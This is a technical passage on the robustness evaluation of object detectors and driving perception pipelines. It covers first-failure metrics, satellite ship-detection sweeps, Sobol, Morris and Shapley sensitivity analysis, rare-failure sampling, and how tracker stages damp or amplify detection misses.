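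B scores higher on retention partly because it starts lower, and a detector that is poor in all conditions can retain 100%. The worst-case score avoids both problems but depends on which tests are included, since adding a harsher level can lower it but not raise it. None of these numbers can replace the curves, and a table of scores by corruption and severity takes up little space.

### The severity of first failure

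A summary can also give the first-failure severity, which is the lowest severity s at which the score P(s) falls below a required score P*. Ideally, this severity is given in a physical unit.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead define first failure for each image. They increase a synthetic weather effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5% and record the first strength at which the detector's output differs from its output on the clean image, either because the class changes or because the boxes overlap too little. The mean of this strength over all images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC). They test four detectors on 100 images under seven conditions. The table gives the AFFC for three of these conditions, with the standard deviation over images in brackets, and the average AFFC over all seven.

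| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.72 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.44 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.43 |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.21) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.40 |

Pettersen and Zhu read Faster R-CNN's 0.70 as a limit above which one should expect it to fail, but 0.70 is an average, and many images fail at lower strengths. If the failure strengths were normally distributed, about one image in six would fail below 0.52. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe limit may need to account for the standard deviation. A low percentile, such as the strength at which 1% of images have failed, would be more direct, although estimating it would take far more than 100 images.

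A more serious weakness is that failure is defined by comparing the detector's output with its own output on the clean image rather than with the ground truth, so a pedestrian the detector misses in both images does not count as a failure. A network that produced the same box for every image would have a perfect AFFC of 1. Han and colleagues' sensitivity score, which adds up changes in confidence and box overlap, plus unmatched boxes, also measures change instead of error. Such scores need no labels and are useful for finding fragile scenes, but a safety claim needs failures measured against labelled objects.

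The image software may also cause some first failures. All four detectors' confidence fell sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow and then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute such jumps to the way the software draws the effect, so the low snow scores may be weak evidence about the effect of snow itself. Such a recovery also rules out shortcuts such as binary search, which would need about six runs per image instead of up to 40 but finds the first failure only if an image that has failed once also fails at every higher strength.

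### Differences between protocols

Two benchmarks can use the same corruption names and still run different tests. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* documents that several detection benchmarks adopted the ImageNet-C corruptions but changed the settings. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared cameras, reports the mean score at severity 5 on one dataset and at severity 2 on the other. Han and colleagues apply their six lidar corruptions only at severity 4 of 5, which gives one point on each severity curve.

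Named severity levels are no more comparable across corruptions than numbered ones. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind its easy, moderate and hard levels. Between easy and hard, the lidar fog parameter grows 25-fold, from 0.008 to 0.2, while the brightness factor for dark images falls only from 0.5 to 0.3. An average over the two corruptions therefore combines a wide range of fog with a narrow range of darkness.

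Training rules probably matter even more. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) train only on clean nuScenes data and test with corrupted camera images, corrupted lidar data or both. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead pretrain the image part of their detector on all the corruption types in their test benchmark.

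Their detector reaches an AP of 86.7 for cars in combined fog and snow, compared with 62.6 for an earlier detector. Part of that 24-point lead may come from training on the same synthetic effects used in the test. The result is still useful to developers who plan to train on similar data, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform under a degradation missing from its training data.

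### Ships in degraded satellite images

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (September 2026), a study of satellite images, has an unusually complete set of sweeps. Detecting ships on board satellites can save time and bandwidth, but the raw images there are blurrier and noisier than the restored products analysts use on the ground. The study therefore examined how much image quality a ship detector needs.

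The study started from 47 scenes with a ground resolution of 50 cm per pixel and more than 24,000 labelled ships. It blurred each image to a chosen modulation transfer function (MTF) value at the Nyquist frequency, resampled it to 100 or 200 cm per pixel, and then added noise that grew with brightness. These effects occur in the same order in a real camera. At each resolution, the study tested eight blur levels, ten noise levels and eight combinations of the two, and trained three small detectors for every setting.

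The table gives AP at 50% box overlap for the nominal setting and the extremes. Nominal blur leaves 10% of contrast at the Nyquist frequency, and severe blur leaves 0.5%. Nominal noise means signal-to-noise ratios of 100 and 250 at a darker and a brighter reference level, and severe noise means 5 and 10. (The study's tables label these ratios as decibels, but its equations use them as plain ratios.)

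| Detector | Resolution | Nominal | Severe blur | Severe noise | Both severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoDet | 100 cm | 0.271 | 0.246 | 0.239 | 0.201 |
| YOLOv5s | 100 cm | 0.383 | 0.327 | 0.331 | 0.230 |
| YOLOX-S | 100 cm | 0.336 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.251 |
| NanoDet | 200 cm | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| YOLOv5s | 200 cm | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.166 |
| YOLOX-S | 200 cm | 0.301 | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.168 |

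Ground resolution had the most consistent effect. Both YOLO detectors scored lower at 200 cm than at 100 cm in all 26 settings, by an average of 6.7 points for YOLOv5s and 5.0 for YOLOX-S. NanoDet scored lower in 24 settings, tied in one, and scored higher in one.

Moderate blur and noise often made little difference. At 100 cm, YOLOX-S's score stayed between 0.333 and 0.342 while the contrast at the Nyquist frequency fell from 25% to 7%. The study suggests that designers could relax some optical requirements in ranges where performance changes this little.

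Scores at many neighbouring settings were also out of order. At 100 cm, NanoDet scored 0.271 with nominal noise but 0.296 with about three times as much. Noise is unlikely to help a detector find ships, and each network was trained only once, so random differences in training may account for the reversals. The seed-to-seed variation of 0.02 to 0.03 in *RipBench* comes from a different task, but it suggests that gaps of this size deserve little weight.

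The effect of resolution is much harder to attribute to training noise. All 26 independently trained pairs favoured 100 cm, and the chance of that would be about one in 67 million if resolution had no effect. The sharpest drop in the combined blur and noise sweep at 200 cm is probably also more than training noise, at least for YOLOv5s and NanoDet. Between the third most severe combination and the second, the score fell from 0.246 to 0.170 for YOLOv5s and from 0.200 to 0.127 for NanoDet. It fell less for YOLOX-S, from 0.244 to 0.204.

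Retraining for every setting also means that the study's scores estimate what a detector can achieve once adapted to a given camera, which is what a satellite designer choosing that camera needs to know. They do not measure how much a finished network would lose if its images deteriorated in orbit. Such a network would probably lose more, because the images would be unlike its training data. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich's windscreen experiment supports this expectation, since their network performed best at the average blur level of its training images. Running the study's nominal networks on all the other test sets would have measured the sensitivity of a fixed ship detector without further training.

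### When one factor at a time is enough

For five factors at six levels each, counting the clean level, one-factor sweeps need 26 test runs, whereas a full grid needs 6⁵, or 7,776. If the network is fixed, each run only repeats inference on the test scenes. The sweeps save far more computing time when every setting requires new training, as in the ship study, where training one network took about ten hours on two graphics processors.

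This makes the method well suited to screening many factors and finding sharp drops in performance, around which the engineer can then test more levels. It can also refute a claim that a detector meets a requirement. If the detector misses too many pedestrians in fog alone, it has failed, and no further combinations need to be tested. A pass is weaker evidence because it applies only when the other factors are at their fixed values.

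In the ship study, severe noise lowered the YOLOv5s score by 0.052 at 100 cm resolution and by 0.093 at 200 cm, so a noise sweep at the finer resolution would have underestimated the loss at the coarser one. The joint loss from blur and noise also exceeded the sum of their separate losses in five of the table's six rows, by 0.013 to 0.058. For YOLOv5s at 100 cm, severe blur alone lowered the score by 0.056, so the separate losses sum to 0.108, but the joint loss was 0.153. Each excess is calculated from the scores of four separately trained networks, so random variation between training runs could account for much of it.

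Screening factors one at a time can also miss interactions. A factor with a flat curve may still reduce performance when combined with another, as in the toy detector that worked on blurred daylight images and sharp dark images but failed on blurred dark ones. An engineer who drops every factor with a flat curve could therefore fail to test a dangerous combination.

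## Varying several factors together

Suppose blur and darkness are independent, each is severe 10% of the time, and a detector misses a pedestrian only when both are severe. An engineer who varies one factor while keeping the other mild will see no sensitivity, yet the detector fails 1% of the time. Varying the factors together can reveal such failures, but the engineer then needs a way to divide the resulting variation in the detector's performance among the factors.

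### First-order and total Sobol indices

Let Y be 1 when the detector fails and 0 when it does not. Its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. When blur is severe, the chance of failure is 0.1, and otherwise it is zero. The variance of this conditional chance is 0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The first-order Sobol index of blur is the ratio of the two variances:

S(blur) = Var(E[Y | blur]) / Var(Y) = 0.0009 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.09.

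Darkness also has a first-order index of 0.09, by symmetry. The two first-order indices account for only 0.18 of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.82. A factor's total index is its first-order index plus every interaction that involves it, so both totals are 0.09 + 0.82 = 0.91.

First-order indices of independent factors add up to 1 or less. Total indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction counts once for each factor in it.

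Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that the two indices suit different decisions. The first-order index estimates how much variance would disappear, on average, if the engineer held a factor constant, so it helps the engineer decide which factor to control first. A total index near zero justifies fixing a factor and leaving it out of further tests. Someone who dropped blur because its first-order index was only 0.09 would remove the failure from the test.

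### What a Sobol analysis costs

Estimating the conditional averages directly would need a simulation inside a simulation. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe a standard design that avoids this:

1. Draw N random settings of all d factors as the rows of a table A, and another N as a table B.
2. For each factor k, copy A and replace column k with column k of B. Call the result C(k).
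3. Run the system on every row of A, B and the d tables C(k), which takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. Compare the outputs of A and C(k), whose rows differ only in factor k. Half their mean squared difference, divided by the variance of the output, is the total index of k.
5. Compare the outputs of B and C(k), whose rows share only factor k. Their covariance, divided by the variance, is the first-order index.

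With five factors and N = 1,000, the design needs 7,000 runs per frame. At 0.05 seconds per run, covering all 6,019 nuScenes validation frames would take 24 days on one processor. The 26 settings of a one-factor study would take about two hours.

Estimates from even 7,000 runs may still be rough. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, report that estimating one factor's index to within 10% usually takes about 10,000 runs, although more evenly spread samples can sometimes reduce this tenfold.

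Grouping settings also saves runs. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) suggests combining the parameters that belong to one type of image change. If a rain model has separate settings for drop size, density and angle, the engineer can swap all three columns at once and obtain one index for rain, but that index does not separate the effect of drop size from that of angle.

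A more tempting saving is to run each setting on a different random scene. The differences between scenes then act as noise in the output, which Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, show can severely inflate total indices. They add a dummy factor that has no effect on the system. Any total index T₀ that the dummy receives must come from noise, so they correct the measured indices S′ and T′ of the real factors as follows:

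S = S′ / (1 − T₀) and T = (T′ − T₀) / (1 − T₀).

If the dummy's index is 0.20 and fog has a measured first-order index of 0.16 and a total index of 0.36, both of fog's corrected indices are 0.20, so the apparently large interaction was noise. The correction assumes that noise depends on the factors only by scaling with the output. This is doubtful for a detector, because differences between scenes probably matter most near the severity at which objects start to disappear. Running every setting on the same scenes with the same random seeds avoids most of the problem.

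### Morris screening

The Morris method takes fewer runs to find which factors are worth a full analysis. It starts at a random setting, changes the factors one after another, and repeats this from other random starting points. Each step gives an elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the step size. With d factors and r repetitions, the method takes r(d + 1) runs, or 60 for five factors and ten repetitions.

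Two statistics summarise the results for each factor. The mean absolute effect, μ*, measures the factor's influence. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, measures how much that influence varies from one setting to another. This variation comes from either a nonlinear response or an interaction with other factors.

The toy detector's score is 0.9 − 0.4bd, where blur b and darkness d both range from 0 to 1. The elementary effect of blur is −0.4d. At darkness levels of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, this effect equals 0, −0.13, −0.27 and −0.40, so its mean absolute value μ* is 0.20 and its standard deviation σ is 0.15.

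Iooss and Lemaître applied the method to a river flooding model with eight inputs. After 45 runs, they concluded that three inputs had no influence and fixed them for the rest of the analysis.

A few random starts can still miss a small region where the pipeline fails. Suppose blur matters only at the darkest of ten equally likely brightness levels. Ten random starts then have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never changing blur at that level, and blur would appear to have no effect.

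In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) give some evidence on how well the Morris method works for neural networks. They treated each of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits as a factor, ranked the pixels with several methods, and tested how well the top-ranked pixels alone identified the digit. Morris and total Sobol indices gave the best rankings, while some other global methods were inconsistent. This supports trying Morris first, but because the factors were pixels, it doesn't show how well Morris ranks degradations such as blur and fog.

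### Grids and Latin hypercubes

A full grid with six values for each of five factors takes 7,776 runs. Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of runs more efficiently. As *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) explains, it divides each factor's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and places exactly one run in each interval. A design of 100 runs therefore tries 100 values of every factor.

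*ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks on object detectors, varies five factors with 4, 10, 5, 9 and 3 options, which make 5,400 combinations. It tests 100 of them, chosen by a version of this method that balances the options. These 100 runs are enough to estimate each factor's average effect, but not the interactions between factors. In 14 of the runs, the detector missed the object even without an attack, so those runs could not measure the attack's effect.

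A random Latin hypercube can cover the factors poorly. In an extreme case, blur and darkness increase together across the runs, and no analysis can separate their effects. Designers therefore choose Latin hypercubes that keep the runs far apart or the factors uncorrelated. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015), in *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, compared Latin hypercubes with purely random samples and with Sobol sequences, which are evenly spread points. Sobol sequences were generally the most efficient at estimating averages, and Latin hypercubes beat them only for certain functions and small samples.

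Covering each factor well does not guarantee covering their combinations. In the opening example, 100 purely random runs have a 37% chance of including none where blur and darkness are both severe. A random Latin hypercube always includes ten runs with severe blur and ten with severe darkness, but there is still a 33% chance that no run has both. If the engineer already suspects that combination, they can test it deliberately in one run.

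### Polynomial chaos, step by step

A surrogate model can make a Sobol analysis practical by reducing the number of model runs it needs. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a smooth statistical surface to 100 runs of their flood model and calculated the indices from it. For the cost output, all ten indices were within 17% of the values they had obtained from 70 million runs of the flood model.

Generalised polynomial chaos is a surrogate made of polynomials, and its Sobol indices follow directly from its coefficients. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with chaotic behaviour. The method has four steps:

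1. Give each factor a probability distribution and choose polynomials that are orthogonal under it, which means that the average product of any two different ones is zero. Legendre polynomials suit uniform distributions, and Jacobi polynomials suit Beta distributions, which are bounded and can take many shapes.
2. Multiply the polynomials of the different factors together and keep all products up to a total degree p. For d factors, this gives (d + p)!/(d! p!) terms, or 126 for five factors and degree 4.
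3. Run the real system at sampled settings and fit a coefficient to each term, usually by least squares.
4. Square each coefficient and multiply it by the mean square of its polynomial. The result is that term's contribution to the variance. Terms containing only blur add up to blur's first-order share, and terms containing blur and darkness add up to their interaction.

The toy detector shows how this works. Rescale blur and darkness to variables u and v that are uniform between −1 and 1. The score 0.9 − 0.4bd then becomes

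0.8 − 0.1u − 0.1v − 0.1uv.

The mean square is 1/3 for u and for v, and 1/9 for uv. The three terms therefore contribute variance in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1, so each first-order index is 3/7, or 0.43, and the interaction index is 1/7, or 0.14.

A real network is not an exact polynomial, so the engineer also has to test the surrogate on runs that were not used to fit it. In *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis*, Ben Said, Alfonsi and colleagues (2025) warn that the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of factors and can exceed the number of runs. Sparse methods, which keep only the most useful terms, reduce this problem.

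### Weld seams and car emblems

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, applied the method to two factory inspection networks. The first sorts images of aluminium welds into good welds and five kinds of defect. The researchers varied one image's brightness (from 0 to 2 times the original), rotation (up to 30° either way) and tilt (up to 20° either way) in 1,000 Latin hypercube samples. They then fitted a degree-4 polynomial to the network's output, with a relative error of 0.057.

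Tilt had the largest first-order index, 0.37. Adding its interactions with brightness (0.162), with rotation (0.096) and with both together (0.061) gives a total index of 0.689. The table shows the same calculation for all three factors.

| Factor | First-order index | Interactions | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.253 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.689 |

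The paper's text states that brightness and rotation had the lowest influence, at 0.03 each, but in its table 0.03 is the interaction between the two, and their individual indices are several times larger. The paper also uses "total Sobol index" for a variance that has not been divided by the total variance, which differs from the standard usage followed here.

The results describe one weld image. The ranking could differ for another weld, especially one with a different defect, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether the indices generalise across the dataset. Repeating the analysis on a few hundred images would show how much the ranking varies and, at 1,000 runs per image, would require only modest computation.

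The choice of output also affects the indices. Bahr and colleagues analysed the logit of the probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), because a polynomial can take values outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. On the logit scale, a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. Some of the variance may therefore come from changes in confidence that do not alter the network's decision.

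The second network checks whether workers at BMW have mounted the correct emblem on a car. The team physically varied the lighting and the angle, taking 100 photographs at up to 7,000 lux and at any rotation. The first-order indices were 0.229 for brightness and 0.368 for rotation, while their interaction was largest at 0.403. If these estimates are right, testing the lighting with the emblem at only one angle would miss much of the problem.

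Real photographs avoid the artefacts of synthetic darkening, but the surrogate was much less accurate on them, with a relative error of 0.23, so there is little reason to trust the ranking of 0.403 above 0.368. The surrogate also has no built-in constraint that treats rotations of −180° and 180° as the same, although they give the same picture. The evidence for some interaction is reasonable, but estimating its exact share would require more photographs.

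### Shapley values and correlated factors

The windscreen study ranked optical aberrations using Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among the factors in it. For the weld image, tilt receives 0.37 + 0.162/2 + 0.096/2 + 0.061/3 = 0.52, brightness receives 0.29 and rotation receives 0.19. These shares add up to 1, so they are easy to report.

Equal division also obscures whether the variance comes from individual factors or from their interaction. In the opening example, blur and darkness each have a Shapley value of 0.5. They would have the same values if each lowered the score by the same amount with no interaction. Reporting first-order and total indices alongside the Shapley values distinguishes the two cases.

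Shapley values are most useful when factors are correlated, as fog and low light often are, because the simple division of variance no longer works. Suppose an output is the sum of two normally distributed factors with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each first-order index is 0.9, because knowing one factor also reveals much about the other. Each total index is only 0.1, because little variance remains in a factor once the other is fixed. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, so they cannot be shares of the variance. The Shapley values are 0.5 each and add up to 1.

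Shapley values can still mislead. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that a factor with no effect on the output can receive a positive value. If the output in the same example depends only on the first factor, the second still has a Shapley value of 0.32 because the two are correlated. An engineer who acted on that value might spend money controlling a factor that has no effect. In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) develop an alternative for failure analysis that calculates each factor's contribution twice, once with its correlations and once without.

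Correlation is hard to avoid in recorded data, where the engineer cannot set the factors. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, studied which pedestrians three camera detectors and three lidar detectors missed in nuScenes. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict each miss from the pedestrian's distance, size, speed and visibility, the weather and other recorded details. They used Shapley values to divide each of the forest's predictions, rather than the variance, among these factors.

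Distance, apparent size and how much of the pedestrian was hidden mattered most for the camera detectors. For two of the lidar detectors, the main factors were occlusion, speed and whether the pedestrian was moving, standing or sitting. Weather had little effect when factors were tested one at a time. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that the forest may not reflect how the detectors behave, so they compare its results with those one-factor tests. The weather result applies only to the conditions in the recordings, and synthetic fog tests can cover much more severe ones.

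The table summarises when to use each measure.

| Measure | Best use | Cost for five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Morris μ* and σ | Finding which of many factors to study further | 60 runs with ten repetitions |
| First-order Sobol index | Choosing which factor to control first | 7,000 runs with N = 1,000 |
| Total Sobol index | Deciding which factors to leave out | Included in the same 7,000 runs |
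| Shapley value | Dividing variance among correlated factors | Indices for up to 31 sets of factors, often from a surrogate |

### The indices depend on the chosen distributions

In the toy detector, blur and darkness each have a first-order index of 0.43 when both are uniformly distributed. If darkness is instead zero in 90% of cases and uniform in the rest, the index falls to 0.02 for blur and rises to 0.74 for darkness. An engineer working from the second analysis would give blur a much lower priority, even though the detector is the same.

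Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, show how to check for this without further runs. They calculate which small change in the input distribution would alter an index most, then reweight the existing runs to imitate that change. In a simple model of atmospheric convection with six uncertain parameters, two clearly had the most influence, but the sizes of their indices and their relative importance were uncertain. Another parameter had almost no influence under any of the changes, so a modeller could safely fix it.

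The check depends on how the method divides the range of conditions into regions for reweighting. When Hart and Gremaud gave one parameter an uneven distribution, the automatic division never split its range. The method could then make only very small changes, so the indices wrongly appeared robust. Reweighting also cannot represent conditions that the engineer never sampled.

For a perception test, it makes sense to calculate the indices at least twice, once with each factor spread evenly over the test range and once with the best estimate of the exposure distribution. A factor that ranks high only in the first analysis may be rare on the road but could still be dangerous when it occurs.

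### Surrogates smooth over cliffs

Polynomials are smooth, so they can fit poorly where a detector's output jumps, as when an object's score falls below the confidence cut-off from one severity to the next. Ben Said and colleagues fitted polynomials to a function that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along its range. The fitted curves oscillated around the jump, and raising the degree did not remove the oscillations. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) notes that any single smooth approximation of a jump has this problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forward Problems* (2025), the error in the predicted distribution of a discontinuous output did not converge to zero as the polynomial surrogate was refined.

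A smooth surrogate can also give the wrong indices. Suppose blur and darkness are uniformly distributed and the detector fails only when both are in the top tenth of their ranges. As in the opening example, the true first-order index is 0.09 for each factor and the interaction is 0.82. The best polynomial of degree 4, fitted with unlimited data, gives 0.15 and 0.69 instead, and explains only 49% of the variance. An engineer who reported these indices without the 49% would not know that the surrogate had missed about half the variance.

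Ben Said and colleagues address this by splitting the range of conditions into rectangles and fitting a separate polynomial in each. At every step, their algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the overall error, and it can still calculate Sobol indices from the combined result. However, an abrupt change in the output that depends on blur and darkness together may run diagonally across the rectangles, and the algorithm then needs many small rectangles to follow it. It is often simpler to fit the surrogate to the detector's confidence, which usually changes more smoothly, and apply the cut-off afterwards.

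### Small variance, serious failures

Variance measures typical variation, but a safety claim may depend on rare events. Suppose fog varies a detector's score uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9, and the score must be at least 0.5. In one frame in a thousand, glare from a low sun lowers the score by 0.5. Glare then causes every failure but accounts for only about 3% of the variance, and fog accounts for the rest.

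Analysing a failure indicator, which is 1 when the score is below the requirement and 0 otherwise, solves this problem. Glare then has an index of 1 and fog an index of 0. However, this analysis can take many runs. Monteiro and colleagues give the rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² random samples, so a probability of one in a thousand takes about 100,000 runs. Estimating the indices can take more. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) used 600,000 points for a simple example with four factors and a failure probability of 1.4%.

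Once an engineer has a set of failures, however, they can compute the first-order indices without further runs. Ehre and colleagues describe a method that compares how often a condition occurs among the failures with how often it occurs overall. In the opening example, darkness is severe in all the failures but in only 10% of cases overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure in severe darkness is 1 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, the value used to compute the first-order index of 0.09.

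Several methods collect failures faster than random sampling does. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Subset sampling works toward failures in stages. It might run 1,000 random settings, keep the 100 with the lowest scores, generate new settings near those, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of about one in a thousand. Engineers can also fit a surrogate and add runs where it predicts a score close to the requirement, so that the surrogate becomes most accurate near the failure boundary.

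Subset sampling needs a score that worsens gradually as the pipeline approaches failure. If the output is only 0 or 1, as in the opening example, the first 1,000 settings would give about ten failures and 990 equally good results, with no way to tell which of the 990 came closest to failing. The detector's confidence, recorded before the cut-off is applied, shows how close each one came.

The methods that need the fewest runs make the strongest assumptions. The first-order reliability method finds the most likely combination of conditions that causes failure and treats the failure boundary there as flat. In the four-factor example from 2012, where the boundary was flat, 39 runs gave almost the exact failure probability. If a detector failed in dense fog and, separately, in low sun with a dirty lens, the method would find one of these regions and miss the other.

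## Following a degradation through the stages of the pipeline

A Sobol index may show that fog accounts for most of a car's failures to react to pedestrians, but not which stage of the pipeline loses the pedestrian. Engineers need to know which stage it is, because a better detector won't help if the fault is in the tracker.

### Comparing outputs at each boundary

A stage can pass on, damp or amplify an error, and it may damp the error in one output while amplifying it in another. Suppose a detector places a standing pedestrian with an independent random error of 0.1 m in each frame. A tracker that averages four frames halves the position error to 0.05 m. But if it calculates speed from two successive detections 0.1 s apart, the speed error is about 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace.

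To measure what each stage does, the engineer runs the same recording through the pipeline twice, once clean and once degraded, and compares the outputs after each stage. These outputs have different units (network features, boxes, tracks), so the differences need a common scale. One option is to divide each difference by how much that output normally changes between consecutive clean frames.

The engineer also has to separate a stage's own errors from those caused by earlier stages. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the planned path runs through them, the planner may still have worked correctly. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software module by module, therefore checks whether the planned path hits any object that the earlier stages reported, rather than any object in the true scene.

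Boundary comparisons locate the changes but don't establish which of them causes the failure. To test one change, the engineer can insert that degraded intermediate result into an otherwise clean run. Suppose an Autoware car loses a pedestrian in fog. The engineer replaces only the neural detector's boxes in the clean run with those from the foggy run, then runs the tracker again. If the pedestrian disappears, the foggy boxes alone are enough to cause the failure.

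If the pedestrian stays, the simpler clustering program may still be supplying a box. The engineer can then try the reverse swap, putting the detector's clean boxes into the foggy run. If the pedestrian comes back, the failure required both the foggy boxes and some other foggy input, probably the clusters. Such swaps work best on recorded data. In a closed loop, once the car brakes at different times in the two runs, boxes from one no longer fit the scene in the other.

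### How a tracker changes the effect of missed detections

Trackers usually wait for several detections before they accept a new object, which keeps single false boxes from reaching the planner. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common rule that confirms a track only after M detections in the last N frames. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in five frames. If the detector finds a pedestrian in each frame with probability r, and misses are independent, the chance of confirmation within five frames is

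10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵.

| Recall per frame | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.1% |
| 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% |

When recall falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of confirmation falls by only 5 percentage points, so the tracker damps the loss. When recall falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance falls by 18 points, so the tracker amplifies the loss. Someone who tests only in light fog could therefore wrongly conclude that the tracker will also limit the loss in dense fog.

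Real trackers behave similarly. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, two trackers generally followed drones well in clear air and light fog, but performed much worse once the detector began to miss drones. The robustness of the detector mattered more than the choice of tracker.

### Why fog and dirt make misses persist

The formula assumes that each frame is an independent chance to find the pedestrian. Dirt on the lens breaks this assumption because it covers the same part of every image. A pedestrian on a collision course with a car at steady speed also stays in nearly the same direction from the car, and so behind the same spot of dirt.

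The effect of fog also changes slowly between frames. At ten frames a second, five frames span 0.4 s, in which a car at 30 km/h covers 3.3 m. With a visibility of 50 m, the pedestrian's remaining contrast rises only from 22% to 27% as the distance shrinks from 25.3 m to 22 m. A detector that misses a dark coat in the first frame will therefore probably miss it in the fifth.

In the extreme case, a detector with a recall of 0.9 always finds nine pedestrians in ten and never finds the tenth. The tracker then confirms 90% of pedestrians instead of the 99.1% that the formula predicts, so it misses more than eleven times as many as predicted.

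The error grows with the number of consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, after which five more lead to a crash. With a recall of 0.6 and independent misses, the chance that any given 14 consecutive frames are all misses is about three in a million. If recall still averages 0.6 but each miss has a 95% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 21%.

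*The missing link* (2021), which proposes a template for perception safety cases, suggests that misses may be independent from frame to frame in precipitation but not when a car's reflectance causes them. The car's paint stays the same between frames, so it can cause repeated misses, whereas raindrops move. An engineer can test a recording for independence by comparing the miss rate in frames that follow a miss with the overall miss rate. If misses are independent, the two rates are about equal.

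Many trackers assume that missed detections are independent from frame to frame, which can make a persistent fault worse. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a tracked car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black. A tracker that assumes independent misses at a rate of 5% would lower the estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh added a hidden state for whether an object is currently detectable, which can persist across frames. With this state, the estimate is 0.875, and the tracker is more likely to recognise the car when it reappears. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

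### A robot planner measured at four stages

In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) made boundary comparisons on a planner for a simulated robot that moves a drawer. The planner encodes recent camera images as a list of numbers, predicts how these numbers would change under many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. They applied ten degradations, five to the content of the images and five to their timing, and compared each with clean input on the same 50 tasks.

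At the first boundary, they measured how far a degradation shifted the representation, relative to the change over one normal step. At the second, they fed the same actions to the clean and degraded versions and measured the share of the initial difference that remained in the prediction. At the third, they scored the same 300 candidate action sequences in both versions and recorded how the best sequence from the clean version ranked in the degraded one. Separate planning runs would have drawn different candidates, so the comparison would not have isolated the effect of the degradation. Finally, they ran the robot and counted successes.

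| Degradation | Shift in representation | Share left in prediction | Median rank of clean winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 1.384 | 0.054 | 1 |
| Overexposure | 2.224 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Random frame loss | 0.463 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Stale earlier frame | 0.790 | 0.037 | 1 |
| Stale latest frame | 0.792 | 0.571 | 19 |

The ranking of the degradations by size of effect changed from one stage to the next. Overexposure shifted the encoder's representation almost three times as far as a stale latest frame, but little of that shift reached the prediction. An engineer who tested only the encoder would have tried to fix the exposure first.

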